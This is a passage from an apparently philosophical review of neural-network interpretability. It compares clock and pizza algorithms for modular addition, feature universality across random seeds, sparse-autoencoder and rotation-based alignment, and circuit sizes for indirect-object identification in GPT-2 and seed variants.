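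In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this network's method the clock algorithm and reported a different one, the pizza algorithm, in networks with a slightly different design. Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle.

The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

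The result is the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. The network compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c, which gives the score

Q_clock = cos w(a+b−c).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. By the standard formulas for adding sines and cosines, the average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

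This point lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on half the sum of the angles of a and b, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between those angles.

Halving an angle creates an ambiguity. On a clock face, 1 + 1 and 9 + 5 both give 2, but the first average lies at 30° and the second at 210°, on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The network has to treat the two slices alike, and it can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and doesn't change when t increases by 180°. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can compute an absolute value easily, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The score comes out as

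Q_pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

Zhong and colleagues listed their network's outputs for every input and confirmed that it doubled the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain how the neurons do this, and describes their combined computation as a kind of numerical integration.

Take 9 + 5 modulo 12, with w = 30°. The number 9 sits at 270°, which is the point (0, −1), and 5 sits at 150°, which is (−0.87, 0.5). The clock algorithm computes

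cos: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

The pizza algorithm averages the points and gets (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway from the centre to the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. But its score is only 0.5, because cos(30° × 4/2) = cos 60° = 0.5. If we use the absolute-value approximation instead of exact doubling, the scores for 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.34, 0.40 and 0.35, so 2 still scores highest, but by a smaller margin.

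For 9 + 3, the number 3 sits at 90°, which is (0, 1), directly opposite 9. The clock algorithm gives a cosine of 0 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1 and a sine of (−1) × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The point (1, 0) lies at 0°, which is 12 o'clock, the correct answer. The pizza algorithm averages (0, −1) and (0, 1) and gets (0, 0), so every answer scores zero. The average of 10 and 4 is also (0, 0), although 10 + 4 = 2, so no later calculation using only the average could distinguish the two sums.

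Networks can avoid this failure by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. One of their networks had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. If a and b differ by 10, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| falls to 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but it is 0.93 at frequency 17, and this strong signal makes up for the weak ones.

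### Telling the algorithms apart

Attention moves information between positions in a transformer's input, using weights that it normally computes from that input. A weight that depends on a, multiplied by a vector that depends on b, gives the product that the clock algorithm needs. In the network that used the pizza algorithm, Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights at a constant, so attention could only add. They left the weights as usual in another network and compared the two with three tests.

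| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in the point for a and in the point for b. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the average of the two points, so the two responses are identical. In the clock algorithm, the response to a's point has angle w(c−b) and the response to b's point has angle w(c−a). Their similarity is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network's symmetry almost exactly matches the pizza prediction. The other network's symmetry is 33%, above the zero expected from an ideal clock.

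Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the correct answer depends on the gap between a and b. It is near 0 if the gap explains nearly all the variation in that score, and near 1 if it explains almost none. The pizza formula predicts a low value because its extra factor depends on the gap.

Finally, they removed all but one or a few circles from each network's representation of the numbers. With a single circle left, the constant-attention network answered only 32.8% of sums correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

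To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention, multiplying the ordinary weights by a number α between 0 and 1 and the constant weights by 1 − α. Training mostly produced pizzas at low α and clocks at high α, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn clocks, which the researchers attribute to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary seemed to be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

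Zhong and colleagues also found networks that fitted neither the clock nor the pizza description, because they did not arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments met their criterion for circularity, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. The disagreement may come partly from Zhong and colleagues' strict threshold and partly from the wide range of network designs they tried. Their comparison between clocks and pizzas covers only the networks that met the criterion.

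### What recurs from one seed to the next

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, measured how much networks of the same design vary, using a larger family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers on a clock face form a group under addition. The 120 ways of reordering five cards also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

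Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn to combine elements of any group by the same method. The network turns each element into a matrix (a square table of numbers), chosen so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination. Together, these matrices are called a representation of the group. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, in that order, and adds up the diagonal entries of the product. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

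Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same general method in all of them, but the details varied. In 50 further networks trained to combine reorderings of five cards, the seed affected which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order. Networks most often learned two, one that records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps and another that uses four-by-four matrices. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, the claim that networks share a family of features and circuits, and it is evidence against strong universality, the claim that they learn the same ones.

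In modular addition, then, networks trained from two different seeds may learn circles with different frequencies, such as 3, 17 and 44 in one network and another set in the other. These networks have different features in the sense that their neurons respond to different patterns of numbers. But when the modulus is prime, relabelling the numbers turns a circle of any frequency into a circle of any other. Networks that differ only in frequency are therefore of the same kind, like watches that differ only in accuracy.

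Other researchers disputed the general method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, all reorderings that move the top card to third place form one such block. If one reordering moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth, together they move the top card to fifth. A network can combine many such partial facts to find the one reordering that fits them all, without multiplying matrices.

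The two accounts may be compatible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that the matrices describe the weights well but leave the neurons' nonlinear step unexplained. In its account, the matrices rearrange the vectors within finite sets. Sorting reorderings by where they send one of these vectors produces cosets, so both descriptions could be true of one network. Still, researchers described the same kind of network in two ways, and the interventions that supported the matrix account did not rule out the coset account. This makes any count of realizers uncertain too.

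### One algorithm at a more abstract level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extended the coset idea to addition and argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one solve a modular sum by finding its remainders when divided by smaller numbers. For example, to find 9 + 5 modulo 12, note that the sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 or by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2, so that is the answer.

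A prime modulus such as 59 can't be divided into smaller equal blocks, so McCracken and colleagues replaced exact blocks of numbers with approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. On a circle of frequency 5, each step moves 150°, so the neighbours of 2 are 7 and 9. If one set of neurons responds when the answer is 1, 2 or 3, and another when it is 7, 2 or 9, only 2 gets support from both. They predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this pattern held in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

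The proposal is based on a simple model in which each first-layer neuron adds one wave in a to one wave in b. Replacing neurons with these waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. McCracken and colleagues describe clocks and pizzas as different realizations of one template. They compare this shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which a programmer can write using either a linked list or a queue.

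The two circuits therefore still differ under their argument. They also relate their work to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physically carries out the solution. They place the algorithm they say the networks share at the first level. On that reading, two networks could share it and still differ in how they add.

A later paper by many of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clocks and pizzas have the same circuits too, and that networks don't learn the pure clock in practice. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with the same shift φ for both inputs. This equals

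(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

so the neuron depends only on the sum of the two points. If every neuron is like this, they jointly represent the filled disc of the pizza algorithm. If the shifts for a and b are independent, the neurons represent both points separately. The possible pairs of points then form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Neither case produces the clock's circle in the first layer.

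To test this, they trained hundreds of networks and also downloaded the two that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both downloaded networks, the inputs to neurons of one frequency formed the pizza's disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together. The torus appeared in a third design, which has no attention and gives its neurons the two numbers side by side instead of adding them.

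This is good evidence that the ordinary transformers were not pure clocks, but it doesn't show that they were identical to pizzas. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed Zhong and colleagues' measures over many networks, the two transformer designs overlapped a good deal. On distance irrelevance, the statistical distance between them was 0.21, compared with 1.25 between the two most different designs. On gradient symmetry, it was 0.78, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table, compared with 1.35. They conclude that the two transformer designs are very close on all measures, but the distance irrelevance result supports this much better than the gradient symmetry result does. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary transformers that carried a wave in a + b, so attention did some multiplying.

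### Do the two algorithms pass the test?

The clock and pizza formulas give the same answer to every sum modulo 59, so they meet the sameness condition if their function is only to name the right answer. But the pizza formula gives a weaker score when a and b are nearly opposite, and the clock formula does not. If the function includes how confident the network is about each pair, the two have different functions and fail the test's first condition.

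There is a case for including confidence, because training reduces the loss, which depends on the scores of all the answers and not just on which is highest. The weak scores can also be used to predict where a damaged network will fail, as the experiment with single circles showed. On the other hand, a mechanical watch may slow as its spring runs down, unlike a quartz watch, and both still tell the time. The pizza algorithm's weaker scores caused no wrong answers in the intact network, so this differs from the ferret case, where the stranger mechanism performed worse. Leaving confidence out seems reasonable if a person only reads off the answer, but it would be a mistake if another part of a larger system used the scores, for example to decide which sums to check.

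The difference condition depends in a similar way on how finely we describe the algorithm:

| Function | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Combining approximate cosets | One function, one mechanism |
| The right answer | Multiplying or averaging points | One function, two mechanisms |
| The answer and the confidence in it | Multiplying or averaging points | Two functions, two mechanisms |

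Only the middle row is multiple realization. Its description of the function is legitimate for anyone who cares only about the answer. It also meets the relevance condition, because the Clock algorithm gets the sum by multiplying the points and the Pizza algorithm gets it by averaging them. Someone who shares Bechtel and Mundale's worry about mismatched levels of detail will object that the row pairs a loose description of the function with a close description of the mechanism. But we have counted realizers at the level of circuits throughout, and we didn't choose that level to make the two algorithms count as different.

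The distinctness condition is harder to meet because it concerns the networks that training produces. On the measures that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed, transformers with ordinary attention varied widely and overlapped with those with constant attention, so they don't form a separate cluster of clocks. The two formulas describe two ways to add, but the transformers that researchers sorted under them look more like a single kind that varies.

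The two designs without attention are a better candidate for multiple realization. One adds the two points before passing them to its neurons, and the other passes them side by side. Networks of the two designs formed clusters at opposite extremes of both measures, and the gap between the clusters was large compared with the spread within each cluster. If only the answer counts, there is a good case that the two designs meet all four conditions.

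Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would dispute this conclusion. They treat the disc as a simplified version of the torus, because adding the two points turns the torus into the disc, and they count both designs as using the same class of shapes. But adding the points loses information. On a clock face, the pairs (9, 3) and (10, 4) occupy different places on the torus but the same place on the disc, so a network that keeps the points separate can still tell the two sums apart, while one that adds them no longer can.

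## Learned features in separately trained language models

Researchers can't work out a language model's whole algorithm the way they did for networks trained on modular addition, so they mostly compare the features of separately trained language models. They ask whether two models represent the same properties of a text, and whether the models use the same directions to represent them.

### Neurons that recur

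Universality began as one of three speculative claims in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". If this last claim were true, researchers could hope to build something like a periodic table of circuits; otherwise, they would have to start again with every network.

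Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested universality in single neurons. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model design from OpenAI, that differed only in their random seed. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change to a training run, so models that differ in larger ways should have less in common. They recorded each neuron's activations in one copy over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then searched every other copy for the neuron with the most correlated activations. Searching so many neurons produces some good matches by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer.

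In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, the threshold for calling them universal. In GPT-2 small, 4.2% did. These neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded mainly to that letter and to tokens that begin with it. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), removing the universal neurons significantly raises a model's loss, so the model uses them.

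More than 95% of the neurons still had no close counterpart, but neurons may be the wrong thing to compare. Many respond to several unrelated things, and Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are not the right unit for explaining most of what a network does. A feature can be a direction spread over many neurons, so two networks could share a feature without having matching neurons.

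### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock, called its dictionary. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and σ keeps these numbers from going below zero. Each column of the table W_dec is the direction of one feature, the two b's are fixed offsets, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. Training makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, while a rule such as keeping only the 64 largest numbers in z limits how many features are active at once. For a French medical report, z might contain a 3 for French, a 2 for medicine and zeros almost everywhere else. The reconstruction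 is then three times the French direction plus twice the medical direction, plus the offset.

Researchers score the reconstruction by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

Researchers usually match features between two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They pair each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary and count the pair as a match if the similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7.

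Sparse autoencoders can find different features even in a single network. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. The autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that 53% were shared between autoencoders with 32,000 features trained on a smaller model, Pythia-160m. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports less than 4% when only unique matches count.

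Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About half the features appeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features pointed in different directions in each run, but together they spanned the same subspace of the model's activations, much as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes.

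As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of them could score well. Finding a feature with a convincing description in each of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models share it.

### Nine networks and a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, each trained from a different random seed. McCann is an independent researcher, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The feature dictionaries covered the *residual stream*, a list of 512 numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

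By the usual measure, the dictionaries of different copies agreed almost perfectly. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann also used the dictionary from seed 1 to reconstruct the activations of the other copies. The explained variance was always negative from the third layer on, and its lowest value was −2.11.

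This failure is less strange than it looks, because networks can rotate their residual stream without changing what they compute. Suppose a layer reads h through a table A and adds Bσ(Ah) to it. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If we rotate h and replace A with ARᵀ and B with RB, the layer produces

Rh + RBσ(ARᵀRh) = R(h + Bσ(Ah)).

This is the old result in rotated coordinates, and a matching change to the network's last weight matrix restores the original output. Training therefore does little to make networks with different seeds use the same coordinates for the residual stream. Many networks also rescale the activations between layers, which can make the symmetry inexact. We can't blend neurons in this way, only reorder them, because σ acts on each one separately.

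Two networks can have the same features and still represent the same text with different numbers. Suppose each uses two numbers per text, and network 1 has its French direction at (1, 0) and its medical direction at (0, 1). Network 2 has the same features rotated by 150°, so its French direction is (−0.87, 0.5) and its medical direction is (−0.5, −0.87). A text that activates the French feature with strength 2 gives (2, 0) in network 1 and (−1.73, 1) in network 2. A text that activates the medical feature with strength 2 gives (0, 2) in network 1 and (−1, −1.73) in network 2.

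Network 1's dictionary measures feature strengths along its own axes and sets negative ones to zero. Applied to network 2, it assigns the French text a medical feature of strength 1 and assigns the medical text no feature. The squared errors are 3 and 4, which total 7. Network 2's two points each lie at a squared distance of 2 from their mean, which totals 4, so the explained variance is 1 − 7/4 = −0.75.

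To repair this, we look for the rotation that brings network 2's points p as close as possible to network 1's points q for the same texts. In two dimensions, its angle θ satisfies

tan θ = Σ(p₁q₂ − p₂q₁) / Σ(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂).

The top is −4 and the bottom is −6.93. Since both are negative, θ is −150°, which undoes the original rotation. Rotating by this angle takes the two texts back to (2, 0) and (0, 2), but we used those texts to find the angle, so we need a different text to test it. A text that is French and medical, each at strength 1, lies at (−1.37, −0.37) in network 2. The same rotation takes it to (1, 1), its position in network 1.

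With 512 numbers, the same calculation is called orthogonal Procrustes. The activations of two networks for the same tokens form the rows of two tables, A_N and A_0. The method uses a direct formula to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖A_N R − A_0‖. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, such a map preserves all distances and angles. It can't stretch one network's activations to fit another's, so a close fit means that the two sets of activations already had nearly the same shape.

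McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of networks at each of seven places in the residual stream. The ranges below are across those places.

| Measure, using seed 1's dictionary on another seed | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's activations in the two networks | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
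| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

### Problems with the result

McCann's two main findings are hard to reconcile. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.00. But if the features of two networks differ by a random rotation, their directions should not match until that rotation is undone. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The best match among 4,096 candidates, the size of McCann's dictionaries, would have a cosine of about 0.16, but McCann found more than 0.9.

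McCann's explanation is that the dictionaries' directions agree but the encoder, which measures feature strengths, has rotated. This account can't be complete, because a dictionary has to reconstruct activations in its own network's coordinates. If the network's features rotate, the directions representing them must rotate too.

The dictionaries may instead agree because the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and moved little in training. Their directions would then match regardless of what the networks had learned. McCann does not report whether the autoencoders shared starting weights, but they trained on only 65,536 tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. Repeating the experiment with different starting weights for each autoencoder would settle this. If the average best cosine dropped to about 0.16, the original agreement had nothing to do with the networks.

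The recovery of explained variance is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a smaller experiment with tiny networks that check brackets, McCann gave the dictionaries random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A dictionary can therefore score well on data that matches only the mean and covariance of real activations. The correlations in the table are a better test of whether individual features carry over, and they recover only partly.

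Better-established work, including two peer-reviewed papers from 2021, supports the general idea. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites Csiszárik and colleagues, who studied image networks trained from different random starting weights and found that a rotation aligned their later layers as accurately as a general linear map could. Gurnee and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who joined parts of different networks with a linear layer and lost little performance. But Gurnee and colleagues also list studies that found little similarity between networks trained from different seeds, so the evidence is mixed.

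For transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a way to align two independently trained models by applying one rotation to the whole residual stream and reordering the neurons in each layer. The algebra above predicts these transformations. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models give nearly the same dot products between items, some rotation nearly aligns them. Conversely, if a rotation aligns two models, they represent the same texts as similar.

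*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested whether a rotation could align the activations of models that had each learned a single language. After the best rotation at layer 8, the remaining error was large, at 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target activations, but 93% of it lay outside the ten directions in which the target varied most. More flexible maps were no better at finding matching items. The models agreed in the directions that carried most of the variation, despite differing in the many that carried little.

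### Moving a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. To make one for sentiment, they subtract the average activation on negative sentences from the average on positive ones. If two networks' features differ by a rotation, a steering vector from one should fail to have the intended effect in the other.

McCann built three such vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, in one copy of Pythia-70m and added them unchanged to other copies. They shifted the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and writes that the sign of the effect flips. But the measure, KL divergence, gives only how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the experiment can't show that positive sentiment became negative.

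McCann proposes rotating the vector before adding it as a remedy. This is a sensible prediction, but the Pythia experiment tested only unrotated vectors. The bracket-checking networks support it indirectly. Several shared the same frozen output weights, and a vector along a direction fixed by those weights worked almost equally well in all of them. Fine-tunes of one base model should likewise be easier to steer with the same vector, since they inherit the base model's coordinates.

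Models of different sizes need a different kind of map because their activation lists have different lengths. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom McCann cites, learned linear maps with an offset between such models and used them to transfer autoencoder weights. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) adapts Procrustes to unequal widths to move a task vector, the change in weights that fine-tuning on a task produces.

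### What differs between seeds

The claim that two seeds "compute the same function", as McCann puts it, is only roughly true. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of Pythia models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

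The models became more alike as they learned how often each word occurs, then moved sharply apart when they began to use context. The larger models then slowly came together again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was highest on common words and function words such as "the". On rare words, the models finished further apart than they began, even though each kept getting better at predicting text.

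Networks with nearly identical outputs can also differ internally. McCann aligned pairs of bracket-checking networks, disabled ten components one at a time, and used the damage in one network to predict the damage in the other. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although three of the four pairs had almost identical outputs. Ten components give only a rough estimate, but the networks in each pair apparently depended on their components differently.

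Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, finds a similar split between two much larger models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote prompts that use the construct and prompts that only mention its keyword, for example in a comment. A neuron counted as dedicated to a construct if it was active whenever the code used the construct but not when the keyword was only mentioned.

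The two models had largely similar rankings of which constructs get a larger share of dedicated neurons, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The processing happened in different layers, with the share peaking around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. It also built up differently. For six simple Python statements, including "import" and "break", many neurons were active by layer 2 or 3 in Qwen, while almost none were active in DeepSeek until layer 10. Wilam concludes that universality holds for the content of representations but not for the way networks organise computation.

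The agreement about content may be partly due to the keywords. Wilam argues that the share of dedicated neurons depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is ambiguous to any model trained on English text. Two models could therefore rank the constructs similarly without sharing a mechanism. Wilam also switched off the dedicated neurons for some Python constructs in Qwen. The results were clear for four constructs, marginal for two and negative for "break". There is no such test for DeepSeek, so the comparison between the models is based on correlations.

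### Why features might recur

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that models converge on one shared representation of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind appearances.

Later work puts limits on this hypothesis. Fehlauer and colleagues call it a stronger claim than convergence between models of the same kind, which itself fails for small models and rare words. However, they also find that larger models reconverge faster, which is some evidence for the hypothesis because it concerns what happens as models grow. Wilam's results raise the different objection that two models could come to represent the same things but differ in where and how they process them, and a single claim about convergence does not capture this difference.

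If features do recur, shared training data is the simplest explanation. The Pythia models with different seeds were all trained on the same text, so they had the same patterns to learn. Shared architecture is another possible explanation, since all of these language models are transformers. If either explanation is right, recurrence depends on current training practice, and we could expect it to weaken when companies use different data or architectures.

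*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) argues that Putnam's bet on multiple realization is much less favourable than it looked, because a function limits what can perform it. In the brain, the processes that handle information are entangled with those that supply energy, so a replacement part would have to do several jobs at once, and fewer things can do that. Cao adds that the success of neural network models highlights this connection between function and implementation.

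This argument implies that networks should vary less in how they implement broad tasks than narrow ones. Cao is accordingly agnostic, or even optimistic, about multiple realization for very specific capacities under restrictive conditions. Networks of different designs handled modular addition, a narrow task, differently. Predicting all kinds of text makes many demands at once, so it should leave less room for variation, especially in larger models that meet more of those demands.

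The frequency results fit the argument, since networks agree most on common words, where training pressure is strongest. But shared data would also produce this pattern. The models each trained on one language are a better test because their training text differed. They still aligned in the most important directions, which counts against a purely data-based explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people write about much the same world in every language.

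### Do two seeds realize one function differently?

Two copies of Pythia-70m count as sharing a function, since they differ only in their seed. Whether they also have different mechanisms depends on what differences remain once the rotation is accounted for. The rotation changes every number in the residual stream but no step of the calculation, so, like a reordering of neurons, it is not a difference in mechanism.

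A difference in coordinates does not make two networks different kinds of realizer, so it fails the distinctness condition. The rotations that McCann fitted between seeds all looked random, so they belong to the ordinary variation among networks of one design. If they marked a difference in kind, every training run would produce a new kind.

The differences that remain after the rotation, such as features that only partly carry over and components whose importance varies, could reflect different mechanisms. But these differences also arose between networks of the same design trained from different seeds. To count as differences in kind, they would have to divide the networks into clusters, and averages over pairs of networks can't show whether they do. Some of the mismatch may also come from the autoencoders, whose features differ even when they are trained on the same network.

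Qwen and DeepSeek are a stronger candidate for multiple realization, at least in how their processing builds up across layers. Doing the same calculation in layer 7 rather than layer 18 might be a trivial difference, but an early burst of activity in one model and a slow rise in the other could reflect different calculations. With only one network of each design, though, it remains undecided whether they meet the distinctness condition.

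### A shared feature is not a shared goal

Even a perfect match between features would not show that two networks have the same goal. A feature gives a network information, and a goal determines how the network acts on it. Two grid agents could both represent the position of the green square, along directions that match after a rotation, and one could walk to the square while the other avoids it. Two agents could also share the goal of reaching the square but represent different features, with one storing a map of the room and the other storing only its own distance from the square.

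To compare goals, a researcher needs to find the state that selects the actions and intervene on it. Suppose a change to one agent's activations makes it head for a different corner. The researcher could rotate that change into the second agent's coordinates, apply it there, and see whether that agent goes to the same corner in rooms it has never seen. A failure might mean only that the rotation fit poorly, so the researcher would also need to check that the rotation carries over ordinary features, such as the position of a wall.

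## Completing a sentence with the right name: same accuracy, different circuits

Researchers have used interventions to compare language models on indirect-object identification, a task much simpler than pursuing a goal. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that the sentence hasn't repeated. The missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

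### Swapping heads between two prompts

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between words. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. To find out which heads carry the answer, a researcher needs two prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In the base prompt John gives the drink, so the answer is Mary, while in the donor prompt Mary gives it, so the answer is John.

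The researcher runs the model on the donor prompt and saves the outputs of a few heads at the last word. The researcher then runs the model on the base prompt, replacing those heads' outputs with the saved ones. If the model now scores "John" above "Mary", the swap has succeeded, and those heads carry enough information to decide the answer.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used such swaps to define the size of a circuit. For a set S of heads, μ_S is the share of prompt pairs on which swapping S succeeds. The circuit size at a threshold τ is

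M_τ = the number of heads in the smallest set S with μ_S > τ.

A swap at the last word misses heads that act earlier in the sentence, such as any that detect the repeated name. M_τ therefore counts only the heads that bring the answer to the end of the sentence, and the whole task may need more heads.

He and colleagues measured M_τ in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained with a single recipe, changing only the random seed. In each model they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and swapped all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tried all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs, in case the 14 heads had left out a smaller set.

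| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at τ = 90% | Heads needed at τ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
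| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small and the five Stanford seed models are about equally accurate, but GPT-2 small needs three heads to pass the 90% threshold and each seed model needs two. Exactly one pair of heads passes 90% in each seed model, while the best pair in GPT-2 small succeeds less than half the time. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small with a different recipe, and the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently in each layer. Any of these differences could explain the extra head.

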